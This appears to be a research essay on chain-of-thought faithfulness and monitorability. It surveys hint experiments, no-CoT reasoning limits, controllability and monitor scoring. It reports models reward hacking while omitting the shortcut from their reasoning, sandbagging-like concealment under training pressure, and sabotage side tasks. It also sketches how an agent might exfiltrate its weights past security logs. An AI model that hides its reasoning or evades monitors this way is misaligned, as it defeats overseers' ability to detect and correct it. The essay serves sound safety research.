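Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each. After the hint, 200 answers change to the hinted option and 80 change to the two remaining options, so *p* is 0.20 and *q* is 0.08. The remaining options averaged 40 changes each by chance, so the hinted option probably gained 40 by chance too. That leaves 160 changes caused by the hint, and *α* is 0.8. If the reasoning credits the hint in 48 cases, the simple score is 48 ÷ 200, or 24%, and the corrected score is 48 ÷ 160, or 30%.

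The correction fails when answers that change by chance tend to change to one particular option. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes a test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 198 difficult science questions twice, without hints. The model got 52 wrong on the first attempt and 16 of those right on the second. If a hint had pointed to the correct answers, those 16 changes could have looked like its hidden influence. Hints that point to a wrong answer are less prone to this problem, because fewer models will reach a particular wrong answer by themselves.

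A system can get a perfect faithfulness score even if its model's reasoning omits hints that influenced the answers. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* describes a system that deletes the hint and asks again whenever the reasoning doesn't cite it as an influence. The only remaining answers that follow a hint are those whose reasoning cites it, so the score is 1 by construction. This might be a sensible way to remove an unwanted influence, but only if the system can recognise that influence.

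### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1

Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models, which are trained to write out long chains of thought before answering. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time, averaged over six kinds of hint. Some of the hints were relevant to safety monitoring. One stated that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, gave the answer and left the model to decide whether to use it. When the models used hints in this group, Claude mentioned them 41% of the time and R1 19% of the time.

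Anthropic reports that models wrote substantially longer reasoning, on average, when they omitted the hint than when they mentioned it, so they were not simply being brief. They also tended to mention the hint less often on harder questions.

The researchers then tried to raise the mention rate by training an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and coding problems, rewarding correct answers. They expected that a model that relied more on its reasoning would also disclose more in it. The rate at first rose from its starting level by a relative 63% on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, and 41% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA.

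The lowest disclosure rates came from an experiment on reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the task was meant to reward. The researchers gave the model hints that pointed to wrong answers and rewarded it for choosing them. It learned to exploit the hints on more than 99% of prompts. In more than half of the training environments, the model mentioned the hints in its reasoning less than 2% of the time, and it often argued for the wrong answer instead. In one example, it favoured the correct option in its reasoning, then switched to the rewarded one without giving a reason.

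The result shows that a model can learn a harmful shortcut and use it almost every time while rarely mentioning it in its written reasoning. This resembles the worry that a well-practised trick might become automatic, but the result doesn't establish that, because the researchers measured what the model wrote and did not examine its activations.

How often a model mentions a type of hint can depend on how the hint is presented. In an earlier Anthropic test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned 60% of the hints that appealed to its tendency to agree with people and none of the hints that leaked the grading code. METR found that scores for the rarely mentioned hints were sensitive to small details of how they appeared in the prompt. A rate of zero for one wording therefore doesn't show that the model would never mention leaked grading code.

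### Twelve models in 2026

The largest survey of open-weight reasoning models, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), found much higher rates. It tested 12 models on 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA using the same six categories of hint, and every hint pointed to a wrong answer. In nearly 36,000 runs with hints, the models changed their answer to match the hint 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

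The written reasoning disclosed what drove the answer in 69.7% of the cases. The rates ran from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size accounted for only about 7% of the variation between models. Three developers had two models each in the survey, and the later version scored higher every time, though three pairs are too few to establish a trend. V3.2-Speciale scored 15 percentage points higher than R1, Qwen3.5-27B scored 12 points higher than QwQ-32B, and AI2's OLMo-3.1-32B-Think scored 24 points higher than the smaller OLMo-3-7B-Think.

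Young also scored the same reasoning with a second method, which first searched for telltale phrases and then passed unclear cases to a panel of three other models. The two methods disagreed a good deal:

| Hint | Cases | Claude judge | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
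| Data attached to the question includes the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The search and the Claude judge measured different things, as the professor hint shows. The search required only a phrase like "the professor believes", which the reasoning almost always contained. The judge had to decide whether the reasoning *depended on* the hint to reach its answer, and a model can mention a professor's opinion in passing and then present an unrelated argument. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion study, therefore separates acknowledgment, where words related to the hint appear, from faithfulness. For a monitor, acknowledgment may be enough, since even a passing mention of a stolen answer key is a reason to investigate.

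On R1, the only model both studies tested, Young's rate was 74.8% and Chen's was 39%. Young suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a judge with a broader definition of acknowledgment. The hints probably matter a lot. Chen's version of the unauthorised-access hint left the decision to the model, whereas Young's included an instruction to use the information. A model following an instruction has an obvious reason to mention it. Young also did not apply Chen's correction for chance, which would have raised Young's figures somewhat.

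The overall average also depends on the mix of hints. About 59% of Young's cases came from the grader and unauthorised-access hints, which had the highest mention rates. If all five kinds counted equally, the average would be 63% instead of 70%. A developer could make a model look more candid by testing it with hints that refer openly to breaking rules.

Wrong hints may be easier to notice in written reasoning than right ones. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to R1. R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model needs to explain a hint that conflicts with its own working, but it can leave a hint that agrees out of an otherwise sound argument. Part of the gap may also come from models correcting their own mistakes without using the hint, as in METR's rerun.

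How often an acknowledgment of the hint turns up depends most on which text is searched. A rough keyword count found one in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression. A simpler explanation is that nobody expects a short answer to an exam question to list its influences. Either way, someone who reads only final answers will miss most of what the reasoning discloses. Developers of the newest closed models often show users only a summary of the reasoning, so outsiders who repeat the test can't always tell whether the model or the summary omitted a hint.

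### Cases without a planted hint

Hint experiments show how often reasoning omits an influence that researchers chose. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for omissions that arise without any hint. They asked models pairs of questions with opposite answers, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Sometimes a model consistently answered "yes" to both and supported each answer with a coherent argument. At least one of those arguments had to be wrong, and a general tendency towards "yes" probably produced the answers.

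The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini, an older model that does not reason at length, and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. This low rate and Chen's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet omitted 75% of the hints it used can both be true, because the two figures have different denominators. Chen and colleagues counted only cases in which they knew a hint had influenced the answer, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues counted all their question pairs, most of which presumably involved no hidden influence to disclose. A model could omit nearly every hidden influence and still have a low rate on the second test if such influences rarely decided its answers.

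The method also detects only biases that make a model contradict itself. If a model always favoured the same company in a comparison, whichever way round the question was asked, its answers would be consistent and the test would miss the bias.

### When using the hint takes work

Most of the hints in these experiments state the answer outright, so a model can use one without writing anything down. METR tested whether this explains the low mention rates by making the hints harder to use. It collected 199 difficult math problems whose whole-number answers are almost impossible to guess, and for each model kept only the problems it failed in all ten attempts. If the model then solved one of these problems with a hint, it had almost certainly used the hint.

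They wrote 131 kinds of clue. Some gave the answer directly, while others required a calculation, such as adding 4,002 to the number of characters in a Latin phrase. They measured how difficult each clue was by asking the model for the clue's answer immediately, with no reasoning, and recording how often it was right. They counted a clue as trivial if the model was right at least 99% of the time, and as needing a chain of thought if it was right at most 1% of the time. All three clues they copied from Anthropic's tests were trivial for every model they tried.

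Across 21,272 runs with clues that needed a chain of thought, the model plausibly used a clue in only three without either showing how it worked the clue out or mentioning that it was using one. Even those three may have been misclassified, since the model could have solved the problem without the clue.

That result uses a relaxed standard, which written reasoning meets if a reader can follow each step. The strict standard requires the model to say that it used a clue. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes that it saw itself multiply 8 by 2 in a dream, then adds 7 to 16 and answers 23. This meets the relaxed standard but fails the strict one, because the model has misstated where the numbers came from. Under the strict standard, models were not reliably faithful even on complicated clues. Written reasoning evidently shows the steps a model had to take more reliably than it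 states where they came from.

The study also ran a test closer to what a monitor does. OpenAI's o3 read each problem and the model's reasoning, but not the clue, and judged whether the model had used one. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. It still caught about 99% when the clues were trivial, even though the reasoning often failed to mention them. This is probably because a model that copies an answer to a problem it can't solve has no valid derivation to write, so its reasoning doesn't justify the answer.

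So a low faithfulness score doesn't imply an equally high miss rate. But the advantage may not carry over to decisions that always have a respectable justification available. An agent that rejects a job applicant for a bad reason can usually write down a good one instead. METR lists reviewing a CV, flattering a user and behaving slightly differently during tests as cases where the chain of thought might reveal nothing.

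The study also made detection easier in some ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so the researchers used a prompt that pushed models to use them, which gave the models less reason to conceal that they were doing so. METR notes that Anthropic had similar difficulty with Claude Opus 4. The prompt doesn't explain the difference between simple and complicated clues, since it was the same for both and models often failed to mention the simple ones. A more serious weakness is that the runs with clues used problems the model couldn't solve, while the runs without clues used problems it could, so the detector may have been responding partly to the difficulty of the problem.

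Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion at about the same time, in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They distinguish reasoning that rationalises an answer the model could have given anyway from reasoning that performs a computation the model needs. When they made the harmful task hard enough to require the second kind, the written reasoning revealed what the model was doing. The models could learn to evade a monitor, but only with substantial help, such as detailed human instructions or repeated optimisation against that monitor. Unlike METR, they mainly studied text that models produced when prompted to reason, rather than the separate reasoning traces of models trained to reason.

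*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into a chain of thought and checks whether the rest of the model's output follows them. It finds that task difficulty affects how much the answer depends on the written reasoning.

*unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that a long chain of thought contains many small choices, and that unmentioned information can bias these choices while each step remains plausible. A hint might make a model recheck the options it disfavours more carefully than the one it prefers. The essay concludes that such nudges could produce some harmful behaviour but could not support complex scheming. That seems right for a plan with many dependent steps, but an agent that makes thousands of separate decisions could do harm through a small bias in each one, without any plan.

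Whether a clue is trivial also depends on the model. As models get better at solving problems without written reasoning, some clues that once required it no longer will. METR suggests making bad behaviour harder instead of waiting for this to happen. A model may be able to tell one lie without written reasoning, but if investigators question two copies separately, both have to come up with the same lie.

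### What an omission shows

A model may leave out an influence for reasons similar to the three that keep people silent. It may be unable to put the influence into words, it may not treat it as worth mentioning, or training may have discouraged it from doing so. We can't tell from a single omission which reason applies, but only inability counts towards *u* in the miss-rate formula.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, tested whether models omit hints because they can't put them into words. They asked the same model the same question many times, since a model that mentions the hint in some runs can evidently put it into words. They used three small models and three hints: a professor's opinion, an answer included in data attached to the question, and black squares marking an option. In single runs, at least 80% of the chains of thought did not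 mention a hint that had changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava then drew 128 samples for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* samples would mention the hint.

For the professor's opinion, that chance reached nearly 90% with 16 samples for Google's Gemma-3-4B but stayed below 50% for the two Llama models. Extra samples made little difference for the attached data and the black squares. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many omissions occur because any short account of a model's computation has to leave things out.

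Their measure says more about what a model can report than about what a monitor will see. Suppose the model mentions the hint in 13% of runs on every question. The chance of at least one mention in 16 independent runs is then:

1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

A result near 90% is compatible with an omission rate of 87% in any single run. An agent usually acts after one chain of thought, and its monitor reads only that one. A developer could generate more samples before an important action, but this would take considerable computation, and the developer would need some way to decide which samples to believe.

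The results for attached data and black squares could mean that the model can't report such cues, or that it can but almost never treats them as relevant. The model's activations can help distinguish these explanations. Zaman and Srivastava used the logit lens, the older readout described earlier, and found concepts related to the hint in the model's layers even when the text never mentioned them. If those concepts also drove the answer, the omissions reduce *s* and don't add to *u*. Researchers could test whether they did by removing the concepts from the activations and checking whether the model returns to its original answer.

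Asking the model afterwards whether the hint affected its answer is a weaker test, because the hint is still in the prompt. The model could reread the hint and guess that it had an effect, as Nisbett and Wilson's outside observers guessed at other people's reasons. A correct guess would not show that the model had access to the cause. The guess could also be wrong, like Claude's account of how it adds.

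The remaining evidence suggests that models often don't treat a hint as worth mentioning. The same models acknowledge hints in their reasoning but leave them out of their answers, so they are able to put them into words. R1's different treatment of harmful and helpful hints also supports this explanation. Both results have the alternative explanations given above. Lack of space is a poor explanation, because the chains of thought that omitted the hint in Chen's study were the longer ones.

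Other measures show that reasoning can affect the answer even when it doesn't mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava replaced whole chains of thought with three dots. In many settings, this changed more than 20% of the answers whose reasoning had omitted the hint, and in one setting it changed 60%. They also found that a hint could affect the answer partly by altering the reasoning, even when the reasoning didn't name the hint, as the nudging account predicts. These results don't help a monitor that needs to know what the hint was.

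### Training pressure on written reasoning

Whether training can teach a model to leave things out is easier to test, because researchers can compare two training runs. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a run in which the training put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. It was a small run that did not contribute to any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures:

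| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Hacking-related terms in its reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model took more shortcuts in its solutions but mentioned them much less in its reasoning, so someone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that it was hacking less.

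The 61% fall is in hacking-related terms, not in the number of open hacks. As a rough calculation, suppose the model began with 100 hacks, about 11 silent and 89 open, and the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the signs of hacking. Of the resulting 126 hacks, about 46 would be silent and 80 open. Silent hacks would have quadrupled, but open ones would have fallen by only about 10%. The much larger fall in hacking-related terms suggests that even reasoning that still mentioned a hack used fewer of the words a simple search would look for.

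The report also describes a similar run in which the training process could no longer see the reasoning, and there the model mentioned hacking at a roughly constant rate throughout. This makes it less likely that mentions fell in the first run because the model had more practice, the explanation that the experiment with rewarded hints would suggest. Although it involves only one pair of small runs, this comparison is the section's clearest evidence that training on the text can cause omissions. METR had already noted research suggesting that penalising unwanted thoughts makes the behaviour harder to detect without stopping it.

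If a monitor can catch a hack only when the reasoning mentions it, the minimum share of hacks it would miss rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during that run. We can't tell from these figures whether the model still represented the shortcut internally but had stopped writing about it, or had come to take the shortcut without representing it. Applying a concept readout before and after the training would help distinguish the two. If only the writing had changed, the readout should still find words for the shortcut in the activations, and removing the directions for those words should reduce the hacking rate.

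## How much a model can work out without writing it down

A model can leave a shortcut out of its written reasoning only if it can work out the shortcut without writing. That is easy when the shortcut is special-casing one test. Stealing a company's data without being stopped by several security systems would take much more reasoning, and Korbak and colleagues argue for CoT monitoring on the grounds that a model would have to do some of that reasoning in text. Whether they are right about a given model depends on its no-CoT capability, meaning how hard a problem it can solve without writing any reasoning.

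### Counting dependent steps

A transformer can pass results from its late layers back to its early layers only by writing text. Without writing, a model with *L* layers can therefore carry out a chain of at most *L* dependent steps, however long the prompt is. Each written token lets the chain continue from the bottom layer, so after *N* tokens of reasoning the longest chain has about *L* × (*N* + 1) steps. A model with 100 layers is limited to 100 steps before it writes anything and about 50,000 after 500 tokens.

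One link is much less than one step of reasoning. The J-lens finds intermediate results only between about 38% and 92% of a model's depth, which would be 54 layers in a 100-layer model. If each step took ten of those layers (an invented figure), the model could fit five steps into one pass, each depending on the one before, and would have to write something down before the sixth.

Steps that don't depend on each other can share a layer. Adding eight numbers one after another takes seven dependent additions, but adding them in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs until one number is left, takes only three rounds. A model can also recall an answer instead of calculating it, as many people do with 12 × 12. The number of lines a person would write to solve a problem is therefore a poor guide to how many layers a network needs, and a developer can't tell from the layer count alone which tasks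 will force a model to write.

Korbak and colleagues base their necessity argument on this limit, but the limit doesn't guarantee that people can understand what a model writes. They think people can by default, because models learn from human writing to use words in roughly their usual senses. But this is only a learned tendency, and the number of layers doesn't stop a model from giving words private meanings. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore proposes measuring legibility separately from coverage, which is roughly whether the text contains the reasoning that led to the output.

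*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) lists three ways CoT monitoring can fail: the text may lack the relevant information, the monitor may not understand the text, or the monitor may understand it and still draw the wrong conclusion. A better monitor can help with the last two but not with missing information. When a model needs to reason in text to complete a task, that need offers some protection against missing information, but the protection weakens as models become able to do more without CoT.

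### Adding depth without adding words

Developers can lengthen the silent chain by adding layers or by reusing the ones they have. A looped transformer, which has what researchers call recurrent depth, runs a block of layers several times before it produces a token. A more radical design skips the token and feeds the final vector back in as the next input, so that the model reasons in vectors instead of words. Researchers call reasoning in a form people can't reliably read "neuralese", as Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*

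| Design | Longest chain without text | Example with 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | *L* | 100 |
| A block of *B* layers runs *r* times | *L* + (*r* − 1) × *B* | 200, if a 50-layer block runs three times |
| Vectors feed back for *N* rounds | About *L* × *N* | 50,000 after 500 rounds |

A looped model with a fixed number of loops still has a fixed limit on how long a chain of computation it can run for each token. A model that reasons in vectors has no such limit, because each extra round lengthens the chain as a written token would, but leaves no text. The two bounds for DiffusionGemma, one assuming that people can read what passes between rounds and the other assuming that they can't, differ by a factor of about 26.

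Vectors are also attractive for performance. A token from a vocabulary of 200,000 can carry at most about 17.6 bits, since 2^17.6 is roughly 200,000. A vector of 8,000 16-bit numbers could in principle carry 128,000 bits. No model could use all of that precision reliably, but the difference explains why a developer might not want a model to turn every intermediate result into words.

In early September 2026, The Information reported, citing an anonymous source, that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its new Astra model. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, it might be the worst development for AI safety so far. According to Hashim, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He didn't deny that Astra used recurrence.

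If each step of reasoning takes as many layers as it did in GPT-4, Pachocki's figure means that Astra can fit at most about twice as many dependent steps into one pass as GPT-4 could. That is far short of hundreds of rounds of reasoning in vectors. But depth limits only the length of the chain. A better-trained model may need fewer layers for each step, store more answers and do more work in parallel, so it could solve much harder problems at the same depth.

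Pachocki's own account supports this. In an essay published days later, *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on CoT monitoring is "progressively diminishing", and he didn't list recurrence among the causes. He gave three others:

- Models' reasoning increasingly mixes with messages to people, other AIs and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages.
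- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it.
- Better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they don't reason in words.

*Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary on the model's system card, reports that OpenAI also denies that the architecture caused Astra's lower monitorability. Its larger criticism is that OpenAI still relies on CoT monitoring for key evidence that Astra is aligned. That evidence is weaker if the model can do more of the relevant reasoning without writing it down.

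In the 2025 paper, Korbak, Pachocki and their co-authors asked developers to evaluate monitorability, publish the results and consider them before adopting a new architecture. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that under the EU's code of practice, developers file this kind of report with the EU's AI Office.

### Measuring silent reasoning

Greenblatt considers opaque reasoning ability a key risk factor for scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, he tests how well models solve easy mathematics problems when they have to answer immediately, in one pass. He converts the results into a time horizon, which is how long a person takes to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. METR introduced this method for longer tasks on which models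 may reason in writing.

The method fits a curve to a model's successes and failures. One way to write it is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon and *b* determines how quickly success falls as problems get longer. If *h* is one minute and *b* is 1, the model solves half of the one-minute problems, 80% of the 15-second ones and 20% of the four-minute ones.

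A 50% horizon is convenient for comparing models but is a poor safety threshold. In this example, a model that silently attempted ten different four-minute problems would have an 89% chance of solving at least one, if the attempts were independent. A developer who needs to rule out a silent calculation has to know how long a problem must be before the model almost never solves it.

Human time also combines kinds of difficulty that affect a network differently. A problem may take a person four minutes because it has many steps that depend on earlier ones, or because it has many small parts that a network can handle in parallel. A model's skill at school mathematics may also differ from its skill at working out what a supervisor will check. Greenblatt seems right to present his measure as a proxy.

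The tests described earlier covered other kinds of problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered two-step factual questions almost perfectly without writing down the middle step, but models almost always failed METR's harder clues unless they could reason in writing.

### Better prediction, more silent reasoning

In November 2026, OpenAI published a study of how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data affect monitorability. It measured their effects on no-CoT capability, which is what a model can do without written reasoning, and on CoT controllability, which is a model's ability to shape its written reasoning when instructed to.

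For pretraining, the study used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means better predictions, and developers work hard to reduce it.

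OpenAI found that base models with lower perplexity reason better without a chain of thought (CoT). Some architectural changes also improve this ability. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with the no-CoT capability of models later fine-tuned from it. draganover asks all frontier developers to publish this relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done.

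The link is unsurprising because pretraining directly rewards silent reasoning. The model has to predict each token of existing text without writing notes first, and much of that text leaves out the reasoning behind it. An answer key may contain only the answers, and a sentence may describe a city only by its country and river before naming it. A model that can work out the missing steps in one pass will predict the next token better.

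A correlation doesn't show how much of the effect comes from perplexity itself, because developers usually lower perplexity by increasing model size, data and computation together. This matters less for forecasting, because no-CoT capability should keep rising as long as developers keep improving base models in roughly the current way, even if nobody sets out to increase it.

OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can each increase the other measure, CoT controllability. It calls controllability and no-CoT capability "imperfect proxies for monitorability", with good reason. A model that could solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, in which case a monitor loses nothing, and one that can follow an instruction about the style of its reasoning may have no tendency to hide anything. OpenAI nevertheless relies on the two measures together to predict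 that CoT monitoring will get harder as models scale.

Developers can offset some of this by using a smaller model that reasons for longer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that such a model can match a larger one and be easier to monitor. The developer pays for the extra tokens, but more of the work appears in text. This helps less if smaller models also improve at silent reasoning, and it doesn't help with tasks that only the largest model can do.

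*Monitorability Is Trainable* instead rewards models for writing reasoning that helps a monitor predict their behaviour. This improved monitorability in several settings, including on models that had become harder to monitor. The paper leaves open whether the gains last through further training and as models become more capable without a chain of thought. This kind of training can make a model more likely to write down reasoning it could have done silently, but it can't make writing it down necessary again. A developer would therefore have to trust that the model keeps doing so in the cases that matter most.

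### Control over written reasoning

OpenAI's findings on controllability were much more reassuring eight months earlier, in March 2026. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a problem from an established benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid a certain word. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

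Across 13 reasoning models, scores for following instructions about how to write their reasoning ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The models usually understood the instruction, and many noticed in their reasoning that they were breaking it but continued. They controlled their final output much better. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought* (Chen, McCarthy and colleagues) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions 61.9% of the time in its final output and 2.7% of the time in its reasoning. When told to avoid a word, such as "chromosome" in a genetics problem, it complied in its reasoning 5% of the time, according to the paper's conference abstract.

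Larger models had somewhat more control, though the effect tapered off. Longer reasoning and reinforcement learning both reduced control. Reinforcement learning cut the score of one small open model, trained on mathematics, by more than a factor of ten. Telling models they were being monitored raised their scores slightly. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at the time, and began to report it for new models.

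The November finding that reinforcement learning can *increase* control seems to contradict this, but the two results may come from different kinds of training. Reinforcement learning on mathematics rewards only the right answer, so it does nothing to preserve a model's ability to reason in lowercase. Developers now also train agents in settings where reasoning is interleaved with messages and tool calls, and there they do reward following instructions. Pachocki worries about this mixing. Control over messages could naturally spread to reasoning this way, although nobody has shown that this explains the difference between the two results.

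Later work also suggests that the March scores understated what models could do. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) cites studies in which a small amount of fine-tuning, or stronger prompting, raised models' measured control over their reasoning. The low scores therefore partly reflected default behavior, which is weaker protection than an inability. Control also varies by developer. Cheng wrote in October 2026 that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any current model, and that Gemini models in general had more than OpenAI's. Another commenter thought Gemini 3.1 Pro was an outlier in several ways. Even if it was, Google released it before there was a standard way to measure such control.

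*The First Few Tokens Matter* calls it an open question whether higher control leads to lower monitorability. It cites one study, by Haskins and colleagues, in which controllability predicted how much models obscured their reasoning after training on documents about monitoring. This is some evidence of a connection, but it doesn't show that a model that scores high on controllability will use that control against a monitor in ordinary work.

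Control is also less powerful when the model needs the text. A model that avoids the word "chromosome" still has to write enough about genes and inheritance to reach the answer, and a competent monitor could follow it. To hide the content of necessary reasoning, a model would have to write it in a form that it can use but a monitor can't understand, which is much harder than the tasks in OpenAI's test. When the model doesn't need the text, it can leave the thought out. Control therefore matters more as models become able to do more silently, because less of their written reasoning is necessary.

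### One harmful choice or a long scheme

A harmful plan usually includes a lot of ordinary work. An agent sabotaging an experiment still has to understand the code, run it and fix unrelated errors, and it can reason about all of that openly. To hide the sabotage, it only has to do the extra reasoning that the sabotage requires without writing it down, and there might be very little of that. For example, if the agent already has two versions of an analysis and has found that one is flawed, it only has to choose to submit the flawed one.

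A long scheme takes much more reasoning. To copy its own weights to an outside server unnoticed, an agent has to find out what the security team logs, choose a route that the logs don't cover, invent a reason for the traffic and revise the plan when a step fails. Each decision depends on earlier ones, and some depend on facts that the agent learns only along the way. Korbak and colleagues think that harms like this, which involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, probably require extended reasoning.

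A model can carry some unwritten conclusions forward through attention, but it can't send them back to earlier layers. If it reaches a conclusion at layer 70 of 100, later passes have about 30 layers left to build on it. They can also work it out again from the visible text, but that uses the same 70 layers each time. A model can easily maintain a simple intention, such as "prefer the flawed version", by recomputing it whenever it becomes relevant. But a plan that grows each day by a step that depends on the previous ones soon needs more layers than the model has.

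Errors also accumulate differently in one long scheme than in many separate choices. Suppose a model gets each silent step right 90% of the time. A scheme of 20 steps that must all succeed would work about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12), while an agent making 20 independent harmful choices would succeed with 18 of them on average. Writing helps with the scheme because the agent can check its work and recover from mistakes, but it adds little to the separate choices. The ability to reason without a written chain of thought is therefore a much bigger concern for repeated small harms, such as slightly biased reviews or omitted test failures, than for elaborate plots.

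*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) states that a developer who relies on written reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, would have to show that the model can't cause a catastrophe through single forward passes alone. Whether it can depends on what the model has access to as well as what it can work out. Korbak and colleagues point out that as people routinely trust AI systems with more high-stakes tasks, some dangerous actions won't require much reasoning. An agent that approves payments or changes to a power grid may need only to approve one harmful request to do serious damage, while an agent that can only edit a draft needs a long plan.

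Silent reasoning can still be readable. In the two-step questions, the unwritten middle step passed largely through the J-space, where a concept readout could find it. In the miss-rate formula, such reasoning lowers *s* for a monitor that reads only the text, but it doesn't add to *u*. Pachocki hopes to combine the two approaches by training monitors with direct access to a model's internals. Such a monitor would help most with short silent choices, which leave the least text, unless those choices become so routine that they also bypass verbalizable representations.

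## How often monitors miss misbehaviour, and what combining them gains

A monitor that reads both a model's text and its activations should miss less misbehaviour than one that reads only the text. The size of the gain depends on each method's miss rate and how often both miss the same episodes. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) proposes a way to score a single monitor, and the company's later system cards build on that approach.

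The researchers set up episodes in which they already know the right answer, show a monitor some of the evidence and count how often it is right. They use three kinds of test:

| Kind of test | What the researchers know | What the monitor has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | A change they made, such as adding a hint, altered the model's behaviour | Whether that change influenced the model |
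| Process | Solving the task takes a particular method | Whether the model used it |
| Outcome-property | The result shows whether the model did something, such as sabotage | Whether it did so |

The score combines the monitor's two kinds of error:

score = detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate)

A monitor that flags every episode scores 0 because its false-alarm rate is 1, and one that flags nothing also scores 0. Flagging half of all episodes at random scores 0.25. A monitor that detects 80% of harmful episodes with 1% false alarms scores about 0.79, the same as one that detects 99% with 20% false alarms. The first misses 20 times as many harmful episodes as the second, so a developer who publishes only the score leaves out the miss rate.

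The labels can also be wrong, because researchers often have to rely on rules of thumb to decide whether an agent attempted sabotage. If 5 of 100 episodes labelled harmful were harmless, a perfect monitor would appear to miss 5% of them.

### Actions, reasoning or both

*Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read the chain of thought outperformed those that saw only actions, and that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. Most of the leading models it compared were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. A weak monitor improved when it used more computation on each episode, and improved faster if it could read the reasoning.

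*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker et al., 2025), an earlier OpenAI study, looked at two reward hacks that had become common while a model was training on coding tasks. A monitor that read the model's reasoning missed 5% of them, and one that saw only its actions missed 40%. These rates apply only to hacks that the model discussed openly.

Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In *CoT Red-Handed* (2025), Arnav and colleagues told models to carry out a harmful side task while solving a coding problem. Reading the reasoning helped the monitor catch subtle sabotage, but when the sabotage was obvious from the code, the model's excuses sometimes led the monitor to miss it. Scoring the reasoning and the actions separately and averaging the two scores worked best, catching roughly twice as much subtle sabotage as monitoring actions alone.

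Developers now publish such comparisons for their own models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first to include one in a standard model release, in March 2026. Google also compares monitors that see actions, reasoning or both. Anthropic reports monitoring results with and without access to the reasoning on SHADE-Arena, a benchmark that gives a model an ordinary task and a secret harmful one. The developers use different tasks, conditions and metrics, so readers can't tell from these figures whose models are easiest to monitor.

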